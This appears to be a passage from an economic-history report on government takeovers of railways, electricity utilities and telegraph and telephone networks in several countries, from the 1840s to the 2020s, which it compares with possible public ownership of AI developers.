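The GAO, Congress's auditor, noted that Conrail's planners had forecast a profit for 1979. But Conrail lost $400 million in 1978, and Congress added $1.2 billion to the $2.1 billion it had voted two years earlier. A $250 million fund meant to protect displaced workers' incomes for up to 40 years ran out in four. Up to this point, Conrail behaved much as the theory of the soft budget constraint predicts.

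President Carter then said that he would give Conrail no more money, and President Reagan wanted to sell it in pieces to other railways. Congressional staff warned the unions that jobs depended on concessions, and the workers accepted wages about 12 per cent below the industry average for several years. Conrail made its first profit in 1981 and earned more than $500 million before tax in 1984. Thompson (1985), an economist at the Congressional Research Service, lists the other causes of this recovery. The Staggers Act of 1980 let railways set most of their own prices and drop services that lost money. A 1981 law relieved Conrail of its commuter trains. Conrail also got a much better chief executive in January 1981, and it cut its staff from about 100,000 to about 40,000, with the Treasury paying most of the compensation.

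Supporters of public ownership can point out that Conrail recovered as a state company, after about $3 billion of public investment in track and equipment that no private lender would have risked, while opponents can point out that it recovered only after deregulation and the threat of closure. So much changed within three years that neither side can isolate the effect of the cause it favours. But Conrail does show that a state-owned railway can make a profit.

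The government sold its 85 per cent share of Conrail in March 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Eager Investors Buy Conrail Stock, Drive Up Price* (1987) reported proceeds of $1.65 billion, and cash from Conrail brought the total to about $1.9 billion. U.S. Congress (1986) put the federal investment at more than $7 billion, so taxpayers recovered little more than a quarter of it, before adjusting for inflation. For five years, the act of sale required Conrail to keep its lines in good repair and meet a minimum for capital spending, and barred it from selling most of its railway. For three years, almost no investor could hold more than a tenth of the votes. Two private rivals, CSX and Norfolk Southern, divided most of the company between them in 1999.

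### Britain from the railway mania to 2025

The largest crash in railway shares, in Britain after 1845, did not lead to a takeover. Parliament allowed railway companies to raise £4.5 million in 1842–43 and £60 million in 1845, by Lovett's figures, and in one week of 1845 three newspapers carried announcements of 89 new schemes. Shares in one company rose from £4 to £40 within days after the famous promoter George Hudson joined its board. Share prices peaked that year and had fallen by more than half by 1850.

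In 1844 Parliament gave the state the power to buy any railway line built from then on, once 21 years had passed, for 25 times its average annual profit. When the first purchases became possible in 1865, a royal commission considered the idea and advised against it, and the state never used the power. Nor did the state rescue railway shareholders in the 1840s. Strong companies absorbed weak ones, and the country kept far more railway than it needed. Lewis and Offer cite an estimate that companies built 20,000 miles of line when 13,000 would have been enough.

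The trains kept running during the crash because most finished lines took in enough to pay for coal and wages, even when nothing was left for dividends. But a banking panic in 1866 pushed several railways into default, and Parliament responded the next year by forbidding creditors to seize engines and carriages. Creditors could instead ask a court for a receiver, who would run the line and pass on whatever it earned.

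The state bought the railways on 1 January 1948, a century after the mania. An act of 1921 had merged over a hundred companies into four. According to The Conversation, regulation then forced the four to carry freight at prices that often lost money, lorries took much of the rest, and the Second World War left the network bombed and worn out. Two accidents within two days in October 1947 killed 60 people. The companies were still solvent, but they could not have paid for the repairs. The Labour government nationalised them as part of a programme that also included coal and electricity. Shareholders received roughly £900 million of government stock paying 3 per cent interest.

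The state's big investment was a £1.2 billion plan in 1955 for electric lines, diesel engines and new track. Planners mostly replaced what was already there without asking which services people would still need, and by the end of the decade the railway was losing money. Heavy closures followed in the 1960s. A Conservative government broke up British Rail in the mid-1990s and sold it as about a hundred businesses. One of them, Railtrack, owned the track and stations. Its shares went on sale at £3.90 in 1996 and had passed £17 by late 1998.

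After the fatal derailment near Hatfield in October 2000, Railtrack did not know how many of its other rails were cracked. It imposed speed limits across the network and had to compensate the train companies for the delays, while the cost of rebuilding its main line to the north-west was already out of control. Within a year it was asking ministers for money beyond its existing subsidies. The transport secretary, Stephen Byers, refused, and on 7 October 2001 he asked the High Court to put the company into administration, the British counterpart of receivership. Ministers at first offered the shareholders nothing, but after protests from the City the shareholders received about £2.50 a share, compared with a last market price of £2.80. Tens of thousands of them lost a lawsuit claiming that Byers had engineered the collapse.

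The administrators kept the network open with government loans until October 2002, when Network Rail bought it. The purchase in effect nationalised Britain's track, since the Treasury backed Network Rail, but official statisticians counted the company as private in the national accounts until 2014. By then it owed £34 billion.

The passenger operators also came under state control, but more slowly. They ran trains under contracts of about seven years and promised the government payments based on forecasts of passenger numbers. Some forecasts were badly wrong, and the state had to take over running trains on the line from London to Edinburgh more than once. During the 2020 pandemic, it took over the financial risk of nearly all the operators. An act of 2024 then ended the use of private contracts, and South Western Railway became the first operator to transfer under it, in May 2025. The owners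 received no purchase price because the government waits for most contracts to end. Private companies still own most of the trains and lease them out. The Conversation had predicted some years earlier that nationalising the operators would change little, because the state was already paying for so much of the railway.

### Japan's purchase of profitable railways

Japan's private railways were making money when the state bought them. The government had also tried to buy them in 1891, after a financial panic pushed down railway shares, but parliament rejected the bill. The war with Russia in 1904–05 changed the outcome. The army had needed to deal with many separate companies to move troops to the ports, so the generals wanted a single network under state control.

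The cabinet brought in a new bill in 1906. Bogart recounts that the foreign minister resigned over what he saw as an attack on private property, and that supporters and opponents shouted and wrestled in the chamber. The bill passed, and within two years the state had bought 17 companies. It paid about twenty times each company's recent annual profit, in government bonds that paid 5 per cent interest. The owners exchanged a risky income for a safe one of about the same size, which helps to explain why many of them did not object.

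The state's share of the network rose from about a third to about nine-tenths. The state ran these lines for eighty years and was making enormous losses on them by the end. In 1987 it split the national railway into regional companies and began to privatise them, but kept most of the debts.

### Wartime control in the United States

About a sixth of American railway mileage was in receivership in 1915, but the trains kept running and the federal government left the companies to the courts. It took over the railways in December 1917, after the United States had entered the First World War, because of congestion. Loaded wagons had jammed the lines to the Atlantic ports, and companies that normally competed for traffic could not agree on whose should move first.

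President Wilson took control of the railways by proclamation and put his treasury secretary in charge. The owners kept their shares, and Congress promised each company an annual payment equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, about $900 million a year for the whole industry. Officials pooled engines and wagons, sent freight by the shortest route regardless of who owned the track, and raised wages faster than fares. The arrangement cost the Treasury more than $1 billion.

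Railway unions wanted the government to buy the companies after the war. Congress refused and returned the railways to their owners on 1 March 1920, under a new law that promised adequate rates of return and offered loans to weak lines. Guetschow calls the episode a nationalisation, but the government never owned the railways, and this is the clearest case here of a state getting the control it wanted without buying anything. The law that fixed the owners' payments, passed in March 1918 when officials were already running the trains, also required the government to give the railways back within 21 months of the peace treaty.

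### Which takeovers followed a collapse

| Takeover | Had investments collapsed beforehand? | Time from collapse to takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1906–07 | No; the companies were profitable | – |
| Canadian Northern, 1917 | Yes, after a building boom | About four years after the bond market weakened |
| United States wartime control, 1917 | No; many companies were weak, but congestion was the reason | – |
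| Grand Trunk Pacific and Grand Trunk, 1919–20 | Yes, after the same boom | Six to seven years |
| Britain, 1948 | Not recently | A century after the mania |
| Conrail, 1976 | Yes, in one region, after a long decline | Nearly six years |
| Railtrack, 2001–02 | One company's shares had lost over four-fifths of their value | One to two years after Hatfield |
| British passenger operators, from 2025 | No; their contracts ended | – |

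Financial distress was one of several reasons states took over railways. In Canada, the state stepped in because investors had put in too much money and lost it. Investors had also lost their money before Conrail was created, but there had been no boom. Overinvestment and losses do not explain the takeover in Japan or American wartime control. Britain's railway mania was the clearest of these cases of overinvestment, but it led only to mergers. Bogart's figures for 35 countries and colonies also suggest military and political causes. Takeovers were more common or more extensive where neighbouring states had strong armies and where few institutions could restrain the government. Bogart does find that some states bought failing lines to keep them open.

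After a collapse, governments usually lent money first. Canada lent to its railways for years before it bought them, Congress guaranteed Penn Central's loans, and British ministers had been subsidising Railtrack. Each payment made the next harder to refuse, because the government stood to lose money if the railway closed.

Bankruptcy by itself seldom forced a takeover. A court can cancel a railway's interest payments, and the line can then run for decades under new owners, as the American lines to the Pacific did. But Penn Central and the Grand Trunk Pacific could not cover even wages and fuel, which a court cannot cancel, so their trains would have stopped without public money. The Canadian Northern could have gone through receivership, but the government bought it to protect a bank and to keep the Canadian Pacific from becoming a monopoly.

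Customers also could not go elsewhere. A prairie farmer could reach only one line by cart, and commuters into New York could not all have driven. A shutdown would have hurt companies with sound finances, such as the Union Pacific, and every town along the route at once, and each town had a representative in the legislature. A failing AI developer would put a government in the same position only if its customers' payments did not cover the cost of running its models and those customers had no other supplier.

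## Electricity: regulation, public competitors and full takeover

The clearest investment collapse in the history of electricity supply was the failure of Samuel Insull's group of American companies in 1932. Investors lost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the group's power stations kept running and stayed in private hands. Countries that nationalised electricity mostly took over profitable companies.

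### Insull's holding companies

Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's power company, did a great deal to keep American electricity private. In 1898 he told a meeting of sceptical executives that each area should have one supplier, that a state commission should set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit, and that the public should be able to buy the supplier out at fair value. According to *From Insull to Enron* (2005), the executives came round because towns were building their own power systems and regulation seemed safer than expropriation. The number of town systems rose from about 400 in 1896 to more than 1,250 ten years later. Forty-five states had some way of regulating utilities by 1914.

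The commissions regulated the companies that sold electricity, but not the holding companies that owned them. A holding company could sell bonds, which carry no votes, and use the money to buy a power company's voting shares. A second holding company could then buy control of the first in the same way.

Suppose that a power company has paid for a $100 million system with $60 million of bonds and $40 million of shares. It takes in $20 million a year and spends $13 million on running costs. Holding company A buys all its shares for $40 million, of which it borrows $30 million. Holding company B buys all of A's shares for $10 million, of which it borrows $7.5 million. B's shareholders now control a $100 million system with $2.5 million of their own money. If all the bonds pay 6 per cent and running costs stay the same, each company has this much left after paying interest:

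| | Normal year | Revenue up 6% | Revenue down 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | $3.4m | $4.6m | $2.2m |
| Holding company A | $1.6m | $2.8m | $0.4m |
| Holding company B | $1.15m | $2.35m | −$0.05m |

A 6 per cent rise in revenue doubles the profit of B's shareholders, but a fall of the same size leaves B unable to pay its interest, even though the power company can still pay its own lenders in full. Real groups were just as highly leveraged. Melnyk and Lamb (2006) report in *PUHCA's Gone* that by 1931 an investor could control any of five large groups with common shares worth less than 1 per cent of the group's assets.

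Insull's group operated in more than thirty states and had six layers of other companies beneath its top two. He had added those two in 1928 and 1929 because he feared losing control to Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier who was buying up shares. In 1930 Insull agreed to buy Eaton out for $56 million, and had to borrow $20 million of it in New York against shares in the top companies. The Depression cut American manufacturers' revenue by 63 per cent and the electricity industry's by only 6 per cent, but even the smaller fall was enough to bring down Insull's group. Share prices fell sharply in late 1931, the lenders took charge, and Insull resigned in June 1932. He fled to Greece, and juries later acquitted him of fraud.

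The public had held $2.65 billion of the group's securities and eventually lost $638 million, about 24 per cent. Nearly all the losses were in the holding companies and investment trusts. The companies that generated and sold the power could pay for coal and wages out of customers' bills, so customers still had electricity. Time's *After Insull* reported that Middle West Utilities, the group's largest holding company, went through receivership and came out as a smaller private company. Melnyk and Lamb counted 53 holding companies across the industry that went bankrupt between 1929 and 1935, along with 36 utilities that had too much debt of their own.

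### How the United States responded

President Franklin Roosevelt had campaigned against Insull, but he did not propose to nationalise the industry. According to HistoryNet, he thought private capital should develop most utilities. In his March 1935 *Message to Congress Recommending Regulation of Public Utility Holding Companies*, he called the holding companies "private socialism", which he argued the country had to destroy "to avoid governmental socialism".

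The Public Utility Holding Company Act, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed in August 1935, required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and get its approval before issuing new securities. Its most disputed clause, which the industry called the "death sentence", limited each group to a single connected system in one region. The companies fought the clause in court until the Supreme Court upheld it in 1946, and nearly all had complied by the early 1950s.

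The law forced scattered groups to sell more companies than compact groups did, however well those companies were doing. Pérez-González (2015), in *Organizational Form and Firm Performance*, used this difference to estimate the effect of independence on 291 power companies between 1937 and 1960. Companies that became independent grew more productive and wasted less energy, without charging more. Where the former parent had challenged the law in court, prices fell sharply.

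Mahoney (2012), in *The Public Utility Pyramids*, took a less favourable view of the law. Shares in both holding companies and their subsidiaries fell whenever the bill became more likely to pass, which suggests that outside shareholders benefited when their company belonged to a group. Both findings can be correct, because Pérez-González found that the groups were better at avoiding tax and that some had probably overcharged customers, and losing either advantage would have hurt investors. Congress repealed the act in 2005.

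Fewer than one in ten farms had electricity in 1935, because lines through thinly populated country cost more than they earned. A new federal agency, the Rural Electrification Administration, made low-interest loans to farmer-owned cooperatives, which built the lines. Some power companies responded by running "spite lines" through the countryside purely to stop cooperatives from forming, according to *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026). By the mid-1950s more than nine in ten farms had electricity, and the state had not taken over any companies to achieve this.

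### The Tennessee Valley Authority as a competitor

In one region the government began selling electricity itself. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation and sell power from dams, beginning with one the government had started building during the First World War. A holding company, Commonwealth & Southern, owned most of the private power companies nearby. Its president, Wendell Willkie, agreed in January 1934 to sell the TVA a small system in Mississippi for $850,000, but he did not want to sell the rest.

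Eighteen power companies sued the TVA. In December 1936 they won an injunction that delayed much of its expansion until early 1938, according to Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Tennessee Valley Authority*. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in January 1939 because the companies had no legal right to protection from such a competitor. Willkie had already concluded that he could not stop the TVA. According to Financial History (2022), he had asked $90 million for the Tennessee Electric Power Company, and David Lilienthal, the TVA director in charge of power, had offered $57 million. They settled on $78.4 million a month after the ruling.

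At the handover in August 1939, the TVA paid $44.7 million, and the more than thirty towns and cooperatives that would distribute the power paid the rest. Time's *Appomattox Court House* reports that holders of the company's bonds and preferred shares got their money back in full, and that Commonwealth & Southern received about $8 million for its common shares. Willkie complained in newspaper advertisements that the buyers had paid only four-fifths of the company's real value. That would put its value at about $98 million, more than he had asked for in the negotiations. But he was not bargaining freely, since the alternative was to lose customers year after year to a publicly funded competitor.

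The TVA also affected companies it never bought. Nearby private utilities cut their prices by an average of 30 per cent, their customers used more electricity, and the companies kept making respectable profits. But Gioino writes that the TVA's Norris Dam displaced more than 15,000 people, and that sharecroppers and tenant farmers among them received nothing.

### Full takeovers in Europe and Quebec

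Britain nationalised electricity in two steps, the first under a Conservative government. In the 1920s hundreds of suppliers, many with their own small power stations, used different voltages and frequencies. A 1926 act created a public body, the Central Electricity Board, to build a national grid. The board chose the most efficient stations, told them when to run, bought their output and sold it to local suppliers, but the stations' owners kept them. It raised the money by selling stock to the public, and by 1933 it had built most of the grid for about £27 million. Because stations could now back one another up, the country needed less spare capacity.

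The grid dealt with the part of the business that was a natural monopoly nationwide, but left local distribution to more than 500 suppliers, which resisted attempts to merge them in the 1930s. The Labour government's 1947 act merged them, and the state took them over on 1 April 1948. Town councils already owned about two-thirds of these suppliers, so much of the takeover moved property from local to central government.

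France nationalised electricity mainly for political and economic reasons that came out of the war. The Resistance had promised in 1944 to return energy and other large monopolies to the nation, and the country needed dams and power lines that its private companies seemed unlikely to build quickly. A law of April 1946 combined more than a thousand companies into Électricité de France (EDF) and a sister company for gas.

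Italy's power companies were prosperous in 1962, and the Socialists considered them too powerful. The Christian Democrats, who needed Socialist votes in parliament, agreed to nationalise the companies. The new state company, ENEL, was also meant to charge the same prices everywhere and to connect the poorer south.

Quebec is a province, so its takeovers fall outside a strict definition of nationalisation, but they worked in the same way. In 1944 it took over Montreal Light, Heat and Power, a highly profitable monopoly whose prices and service had angered customers for years, and turned it into Hydro-Québec. A second takeover was the main issue in the November 1962 election. René Lévesque, the minister responsible, wanted French-speaking Quebeckers to control an industry that English-speaking owners dominated. He also wanted to end price differences that left remote regions paying several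 times what Montreal did. His party won, and Hydro-Québec bought eleven companies the next year, partly with $300 million borrowed in New York.

| Takeover | What the owners received |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1944 | Compensation that the two sides disputed for several years after the takeover |
| France, 1946 | Bonds repayable over 50 years, with at least 3 per cent interest and a supplement tied to the new companies' revenue |
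| Britain, 1948 | For companies, state-guaranteed stock paying 3 per cent, equal to the market value of their securities; for councils, little beyond relief from their electricity debts |
| Italy, 1962 | Cash in half-yearly instalments over ten years, with 5.5 per cent interest |
| Rest of Quebec, 1963 | A cash offer for the shares, which most holders accepted; the purchases cost $604 million in all |

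The Italian state paid the electricity companies rather than their shareholders, hoping the companies would invest the money in other industries. Edison, the largest, put much of it into chemicals and merged in 1966 into Montedison, which spent years in financial trouble. ENEL also inherited hazards from the private companies. In 1963, months after it took over the Vajont dam in the Alps, a mountainside slid into the reservoir and the wave killed about 2,000 people. Engineers at the previous owner had known for years that the slope was moving.

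The new state companies all built a lot. EDF dammed the Alpine rivers and, after the oil shock of 1973, ordered dozens of nuclear reactors to a few standard designs. By 1990 these reactors produced about three-quarters of France's electricity. Hydro-Québec built huge dams in the north, and its prices are among the lowest in North America. Britain did less well with nuclear power. Work on one station, Dungeness B, started in 1965, but the station produced no electricity until 1983. Italian governments held ENEL's prices down while it was still paying for its own nationalisation, so it borrowed heavily.

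It is hard to say how much of this was due to state ownership. Electricity became cheaper in real terms in most rich countries between 1950 and 1973, including the United States, where private companies served most customers. McGaughey reports that among wealthy countries bills are lower where the grid is public and customers can choose a public supplier. Comparisons like this need to allow for geography, since Quebec's rivers would have produced cheap power under any competent owner. The state companies' effect on coverage is easier to see, because they chose to charge remote customers the same as city ones and to connect farms that private companies had judged unprofitable. But American cooperatives also connected such farms, using cheap federal loans.

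### Uniper and EDF in the 2020s

Uniper, a German energy company, was the country's largest importer of Russian gas. It had promised to deliver gas to more than a hundred municipal utilities and many factories at prices agreed in advance. When Russia's Gazprom cut its deliveries in the summer of 2022, Uniper had to buy replacement gas on the open market, where the price in August was more than ten times its usual level. At times it lost over €100 million a day. If it had stopped delivering, its customers would have had to buy gas on the same market themselves. The economy minister compared the danger to the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008.

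Uniper asked the German government for help in July, and the state owned it by Christmas. The government put €13.5 billion of new capital into the company and paid about €500 million for the shares of its previous majority owner, Fortum, which had spent about €7 billion on them. Fortum is itself majority-owned by the Finnish state, so in effect one government bought out another.

Gas prices then fell and Uniper returned to profit. It paid back about €530 million in 2024 and €2.6 billion in 2025, because the European Union had approved the rescue on condition that Uniper return any aid it turned out not to need. The EU also told Germany to reduce its holding to at most 25 per cent plus one share by the end of 2028. In November 2026 the state still held 99.12 per cent and planned to sell up to 74.12 per cent, according to trend.at's *RWE-Interesse an Uniper konkreter* (2026). The German utility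 RWE had made a non-binding offer with the investment firm KKR. *Uniper-Verkauf* (Seyfferth, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that two Canadian investors, Brookfield and the pension fund CPPIB, had reached the next round of bidding. *Uniper sets $6.6bn investment strategy as government plans stake sale* (Pattanaik, 2026) reported that Uniper planned to invest about €6 billion by the early 2030s. Whether taxpayers recover the roughly €11 billion still outstanding depends mostly on the sale price.

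Uniper's failure was more like Penn Central's than the Insull group's. The company lost money on every unit of Russian gas it had to replace, so cancelling its debts would not have kept the gas flowing.

The French state already owned about 84 per cent of EDF when it announced in July 2022 that it would buy the rest. It had sold a minority of the shares in 2005, at €32 each to small investors. By 2022 corrosion had shut down many of EDF's reactors, and the government had ordered the company to sell extra power to its competitors far below the market price to hold down household bills. EDF estimated that the order cost it about €8 billion, and it lost €17.9 billion that year. The government also wanted EDF to build at least six new reactors, which private shareholders were unlikely to pay for.

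The state offered €12 a share, or €9.7 billion in total. This was about 50% above the market price before the announcement, but some shareholders objected that the government's own orders had depressed that price. The Paris appeal court rejected their challenge in May 2023, and the state completed the purchase in June. EDF made a profit of €10 billion that year. The buyout gave the government little new control, but it allowed the government to use EDF for public purposes without making private shareholders bear part of the cost.

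### How far AI resembles electricity

Andrew Ng, who had led the Google Brain research team, said at Stanford in 2017 that AI would transform every industry as electricity had. Gioino and others have since used the comparison in arguments about ownership. But Ng was describing how widely AI would be used, and many widely used products, such as bread and spreadsheets, come from competing private firms. Governments treated electricity differently because of how it reaches the customer.

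A power company reaches its customers through wires that it alone controls, whereas an AI developer reaches them through internet connections they already have. An office worker can put the same question to three companies' models in five minutes, without any of the companies having to build its own line to the office. No government has given an AI developer the exclusive right to serve a city, as American states and towns did for power companies. A developer may still come to dominate its market, but only by offering a better or cheaper product or by making it hard for customers to switch.

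Electricity is also a standard product. A kilowatt-hour is equally useful whichever power station generates it, so the Central Electricity Board could run the cheapest stations first and leave the others idle. AI models differ in their abilities and in how they answer, and one that writes good legal summaries may be poor at chemistry. A state that merged the developers therefore could not pool their output in the same way. It would also find it harder to set a fair price, because developers bill roughly by the number of words a model reads and writes, which does not measure how useful the answer is.

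AI also differs from electricity in coverage. Much of the case for public power in the 1930s rested on farms that no company would connect. Once a model is running, a developer can serve a remote farm as cheaply as a city office if the farm has an internet connection. Some people may be unable to afford the best models, but a subsidy could deal with that.

An AI developer is more like the owner of a power station than the owner of a grid. Power stations and data centres both cost a great deal to build and earn nothing when idle, so their owners look for customers who will use them at quiet times. In 1902 Insull sold power to a Chicago railway at very low prices because its trains ran during the day, when few people had their lights on. AI developers offer discounts for work that can wait a few hours, for much the same reason. Britain's act of 1926 put only the grid in public hands. Some proposals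 would likewise run computing capacity as a utility and leave the developers who use it to compete.

A household hardly notices which power station supplies it, but a company that has built its software and procedures around one developer's models has to test everything again before it can switch. If switching became too expensive for most customers, AI would also resemble a grid in that the developer would have the sort of hold over them that a power company has through its wires. A government could then require developers to make switching easier, which was never possible with copper cable.

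## Telegraphs, telephones and satellites: state purchase and the crashes that did not lead to it

Governments that bought telegraph and telephone companies mostly bought profitable ones. When the industry collapsed in 2001 and 2002, investors lost far more than Samuel Insull's investors had, but the American government did not buy any of the bankrupt companies. Their networks passed to new owners through the courts.

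### Britain buys its telegraphs

In the 1860s a handful of private companies ran Britain's telegraphs, mostly along railway lines, and their profits were growing by at least 10 per cent a year. Businesses complained of high charges and of offices at railway stations far from town centres. Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, reported that rival companies ran lines side by side between the same places while many small towns had none. The companies offered to merge and accept limits on their prices and dividends. Parliament decided to buy them out instead, and the preamble to its *Telegraph Act, 1868* promised a "cheaper, more widely extended, and more expeditious" service.

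Meyer (1907), in *The British State Telegraphs*, argues that the price was high because both political parties had committed themselves to the purchase before anyone had worked out its cost, and the government wanted a deal before the 1868 election. The government first offered the companies the money they had invested, about £2.3 million, plus allowances for future growth and for the compulsory sale. The companies refused this, and also refused the highest price their shares had reached on the stock market. They finally accepted twenty times their net profit for the year to June 1868. The largest company, the Electric and International, received £2.9 million on a capital of £1.24 million.

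The government then had to pay the railways as well. Most of the telegraph poles stood on railway land, under leases with an average of nearly 24 years to run. When the leases ended, the railways could have evicted the telegraph companies and started their own service, and they wanted compensation for losing that opportunity. Scudamore admitted that he had not known the terms of the leases when the House of Commons approved the bill in principle. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the postmaster general said in 1869 that £700,000 would be ample for the railways. Meyer infers that they eventually got at least £2 million.

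| Date | Official estimate of the total cost |
|---|---|
| July 1866 | £2.4 million |
| February 1868 | £3 million |
| June 1868 | £3–4 million |
| July 1868 | £6 million |
| July 1869 | £6.75 million |
| Actual cost | £10.9 million |

According to *Frank Ives Scudamore and the Post Office Telegraphs* (1980), the actual cost included £2.1 million for extending the network and £940,000 for buying out pensions. Robert Lowe, who had inherited the scheme as chancellor of the exchequer, told the Commons that he washed his hands of the price.

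The companies also stopped expanding once the debate about nationalisation began in 1866, and the prospect of a sale led them to spend less on maintenance. Under the price formula, a company that put off £1,000 of repairs in the year to June 1868 stood to gain £20,000 from the sale, unless the government's auditors and engineers noticed. After that year the price was fixed, and money spent on upkeep would benefit only the Post Office. A later postmaster general said that some of the plant had fallen into decay between 1868 and 1870, and Meyer puts the cost of repairing it at more than £500,000.

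The Post Office took over the telegraphs in February 1870 and did most of what its supporters had promised. It charged a shilling for twenty words to anywhere in the country and opened telegraph offices in places that had never had one. The number of telegrams rose from about 6.5 million in 1869 to 26.5 million ten years later. The postmaster general had also forecast a surplus of £44,000 to £78,000 a year after interest, but by 1900–01 the service was losing £238,000 a year before interest and £533,000 after it.

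Meyer, a firm opponent of state ownership, shows that the purchase price cannot fully explain these losses. In the early 1880s the telegraphs earned enough to pay the interest on everything the state had spent on them. Then the Commons, against the wishes of ministers, cut the basic charge from a shilling to sixpence, and it repeatedly supported higher pay for the staff. Newspapers, which had campaigned for nationalisation, got rates so low that the Post Office lost money on their telegrams. Postal workers had gained the vote in 1868, and before the 1906 election they persuaded nearly 450 of the 670 successful candidates to promise an inquiry into their pay. This is close to what Hart and colleagues would expect of politicians who want votes. But the subsidy was hardly ruinous, since the Post Office was handling about 90 million telegrams a year by 1900 and lost less than a penny and a half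 on each.

### Telephones in Britain and Manitoba

Britain bought its telephones on much harder terms. A court ruled in 1880 that a telephone was legally a kind of telegraph, so private companies needed a Post Office licence to operate (Broadband Breakfast, *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office*). The licences ran until the end of 1911. Most of the companies merged into the National Telephone Company, and critics soon complained about the monopoly. A proposal to nationalise it failed in the Commons in 1892 by 205 votes to 147. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, many opponents objected less to the principle than to the cost of buying the company out before its licences expired. The Post Office bought only the long-distance lines in 1896 and waited to buy the rest.

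Under a 1905 agreement, the state would buy the National Telephone Company's plant at its value on 31 December 1911, with no payment for past or future profits or for the sale being compulsory. The state could refuse plant that was inefficient or unsuitable. The company, which had about half a million telephones and 18,000 staff, claimed £20.9 million. In January 1913 the court awarded £12.5 million, calculated by taking what the network had cost to build and deducting for wear, according to *Claim for £20,000,000*, a newspaper report of the case. The New Zealand Times' *National Telephone Co* (1913) reported that the company's stock fell from £130 to £109 on the news. Investors had evidently hoped for more, as the Grand Trunk's shareholders would a few years later.

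These terms avoided the mistake of multiplying one year's profit, but they discouraged investment. A new exchange usually loses money until enough people nearby have subscribed. The company would bear those early losses, and the Post Office would collect the later profits without paying for them. So the company had good reason to replace a worn-out cable, because it would be paid for it, but little reason to build ahead of demand. The company slowed its expansion in the last years of the licence, and the Post Office complained of inheriting a network with little room for new customers. Any government that announces a purchase years in advance will face a similar problem. Paying for profits tempts the owners to inflate them, while paying for assets gives them no reason to develop the business.

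Manitoba moved faster. Its farmers wanted telephones, but Bell Telephone of Canada preferred to serve the towns, where lines were short and customers plentiful. The province's Conservative premier, Rodmond Roblin, promised a public system with much lower charges and won an election in 1907. Bell agreed to sell rather than compete with a network financed by taxpayers. In January 1908 the province took over Bell's lines for about $3.4 million in provincial bonds. As with Quebec's power companies, the buyer was a province rather than a national government. Manitoba built quickly in the countryside, where each new line cost more than its subscribers paid, and within four years the system was in deficit. A proposal to raise charges caused such an outcry that the government set up a royal commission. The network nevertheless stayed public until the province sold it in 1997, and Bell's parent company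 bought it back twenty years later for C$3.9 billion, including debt.

### The American telephone system under the Post Office

The United States left its telephones in private hands except from August 1918 to July 1919. Albert Burleson, who became postmaster general in 1913, believed that the Post Office should own the country's wires, and sent the Senate a report of nearly 150 pages making the case. Congress showed little interest until the war, when telegraph operators threatened to strike and Burleson could present his plan as an emergency measure. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes what followed.

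On 16 July 1918 President Wilson signed a joint resolution of Congress that let him take control of any telegraph, telephone, cable or radio system "whenever he shall deem it necessary for the national security or defense" (quoted in President of the United States, 1918). His control could last no longer than the war, which the resolution treated as ending when he proclaimed a ratified peace treaty. The House had passed the resolution by 222 votes to 4, after its sponsor denied that it would lead to permanent ownership. Wilson had also given assurances that he would use the power only if the telegraph operators went on strike. He issued the proclamation putting the resolution into effect six days after signing it, although the union had already called off its strike.

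Congress had given the railways' owners a formula for their compensation but left the telephone companies to negotiate with Burleson. Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, told him to fix the amount himself. Under a contract that Burleson approved in October, the government agreed to:

- keep up AT&T's dividend of $8 a share
- pay the company's taxes and fees
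- keep the property in its existing state of repair, with a generous 5.72 per cent allowance for depreciation
- continue the 4.5 per cent fee that local Bell companies paid to their parent
- cover any losses the company suffered as a result of government control

Shareholders therefore kept their usual income, and the Treasury took the risk. The managers also stayed, because the Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network. Burleson ordered all staff to carry on as before, and from January 1919 a board made up entirely of industry executives directed operations.

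Burleson's most lasting decision may have been to order rival companies in the same town to plan mergers. He approved 34 of them, five years after AT&T had promised the Justice Department that it would stop buying direct competitors. AT&T's share of the country's telephones rose from about half in 1907 to 80 per cent by 1934, and Janson and Yoo think that historians have overlooked Burleson's part in this, though 34 mergers can hardly explain the whole increase. Janson and Yoo also doubt that telephones were a natural monopoly at the time. An operator at a manual switchboard could reach only about 10,000 lines, so a growing city needed more exchanges, with expensive trunk lines between them, and the cost per customer rose. Customers benefited from being able to call everyone, but connecting rival networks, as Wisconsin required, could have made this possible without mergers. By approving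 mergers, officials were helping to create the kind of monopoly that others then gave as a reason for public ownership.

Telephone charges rose, although many people had expected them to fall under an owner that did not need a profit. Within a month Burleson had let the companies charge new customers $5 to $15 for installation, something AT&T had long wanted. He cited the wartime shortage of labour and materials, but after the armistice he reduced the charge to $3.50 instead of abolishing it. Long-distance charges went up by 20 per cent in January 1919, with discounts for calls at night, and local charges followed in March. The increases came to about $50 million. Courts in ten states blocked some of them until the Supreme Court ruled on 2 June that the government's war powers covered local charges.

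The system still lost money, and the Treasury had to pay about $13 million, of which $9 million went to AT&T. The company's vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, told Congress that charges had not risen as fast as costs. AT&T's payroll had grown from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and the price of copper had doubled by 1917.

By the spring of 1919 Burleson had few allies left. State regulators resented losing their power over local charges. Telephone operators across New England went on strike in April, but Burleson considered any strike against the government illegitimate. Unions that might have supported public ownership decided they could bargain better with a private employer. In May the companies asked for their property back. They had little more to gain from federal control because they already had their higher charges, which Congress let them keep for up to four months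 after the handover. Permanent ownership would also have been expensive. *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, a statement that Burleson drafted in November 1918, valued the Bell system's property at about $1.2 billion and said that the public saw the cost of buying it as the main obstacle. On 11 July Wilson signed the act returning the lines to the companies, and they went back at midnight on 31 July.

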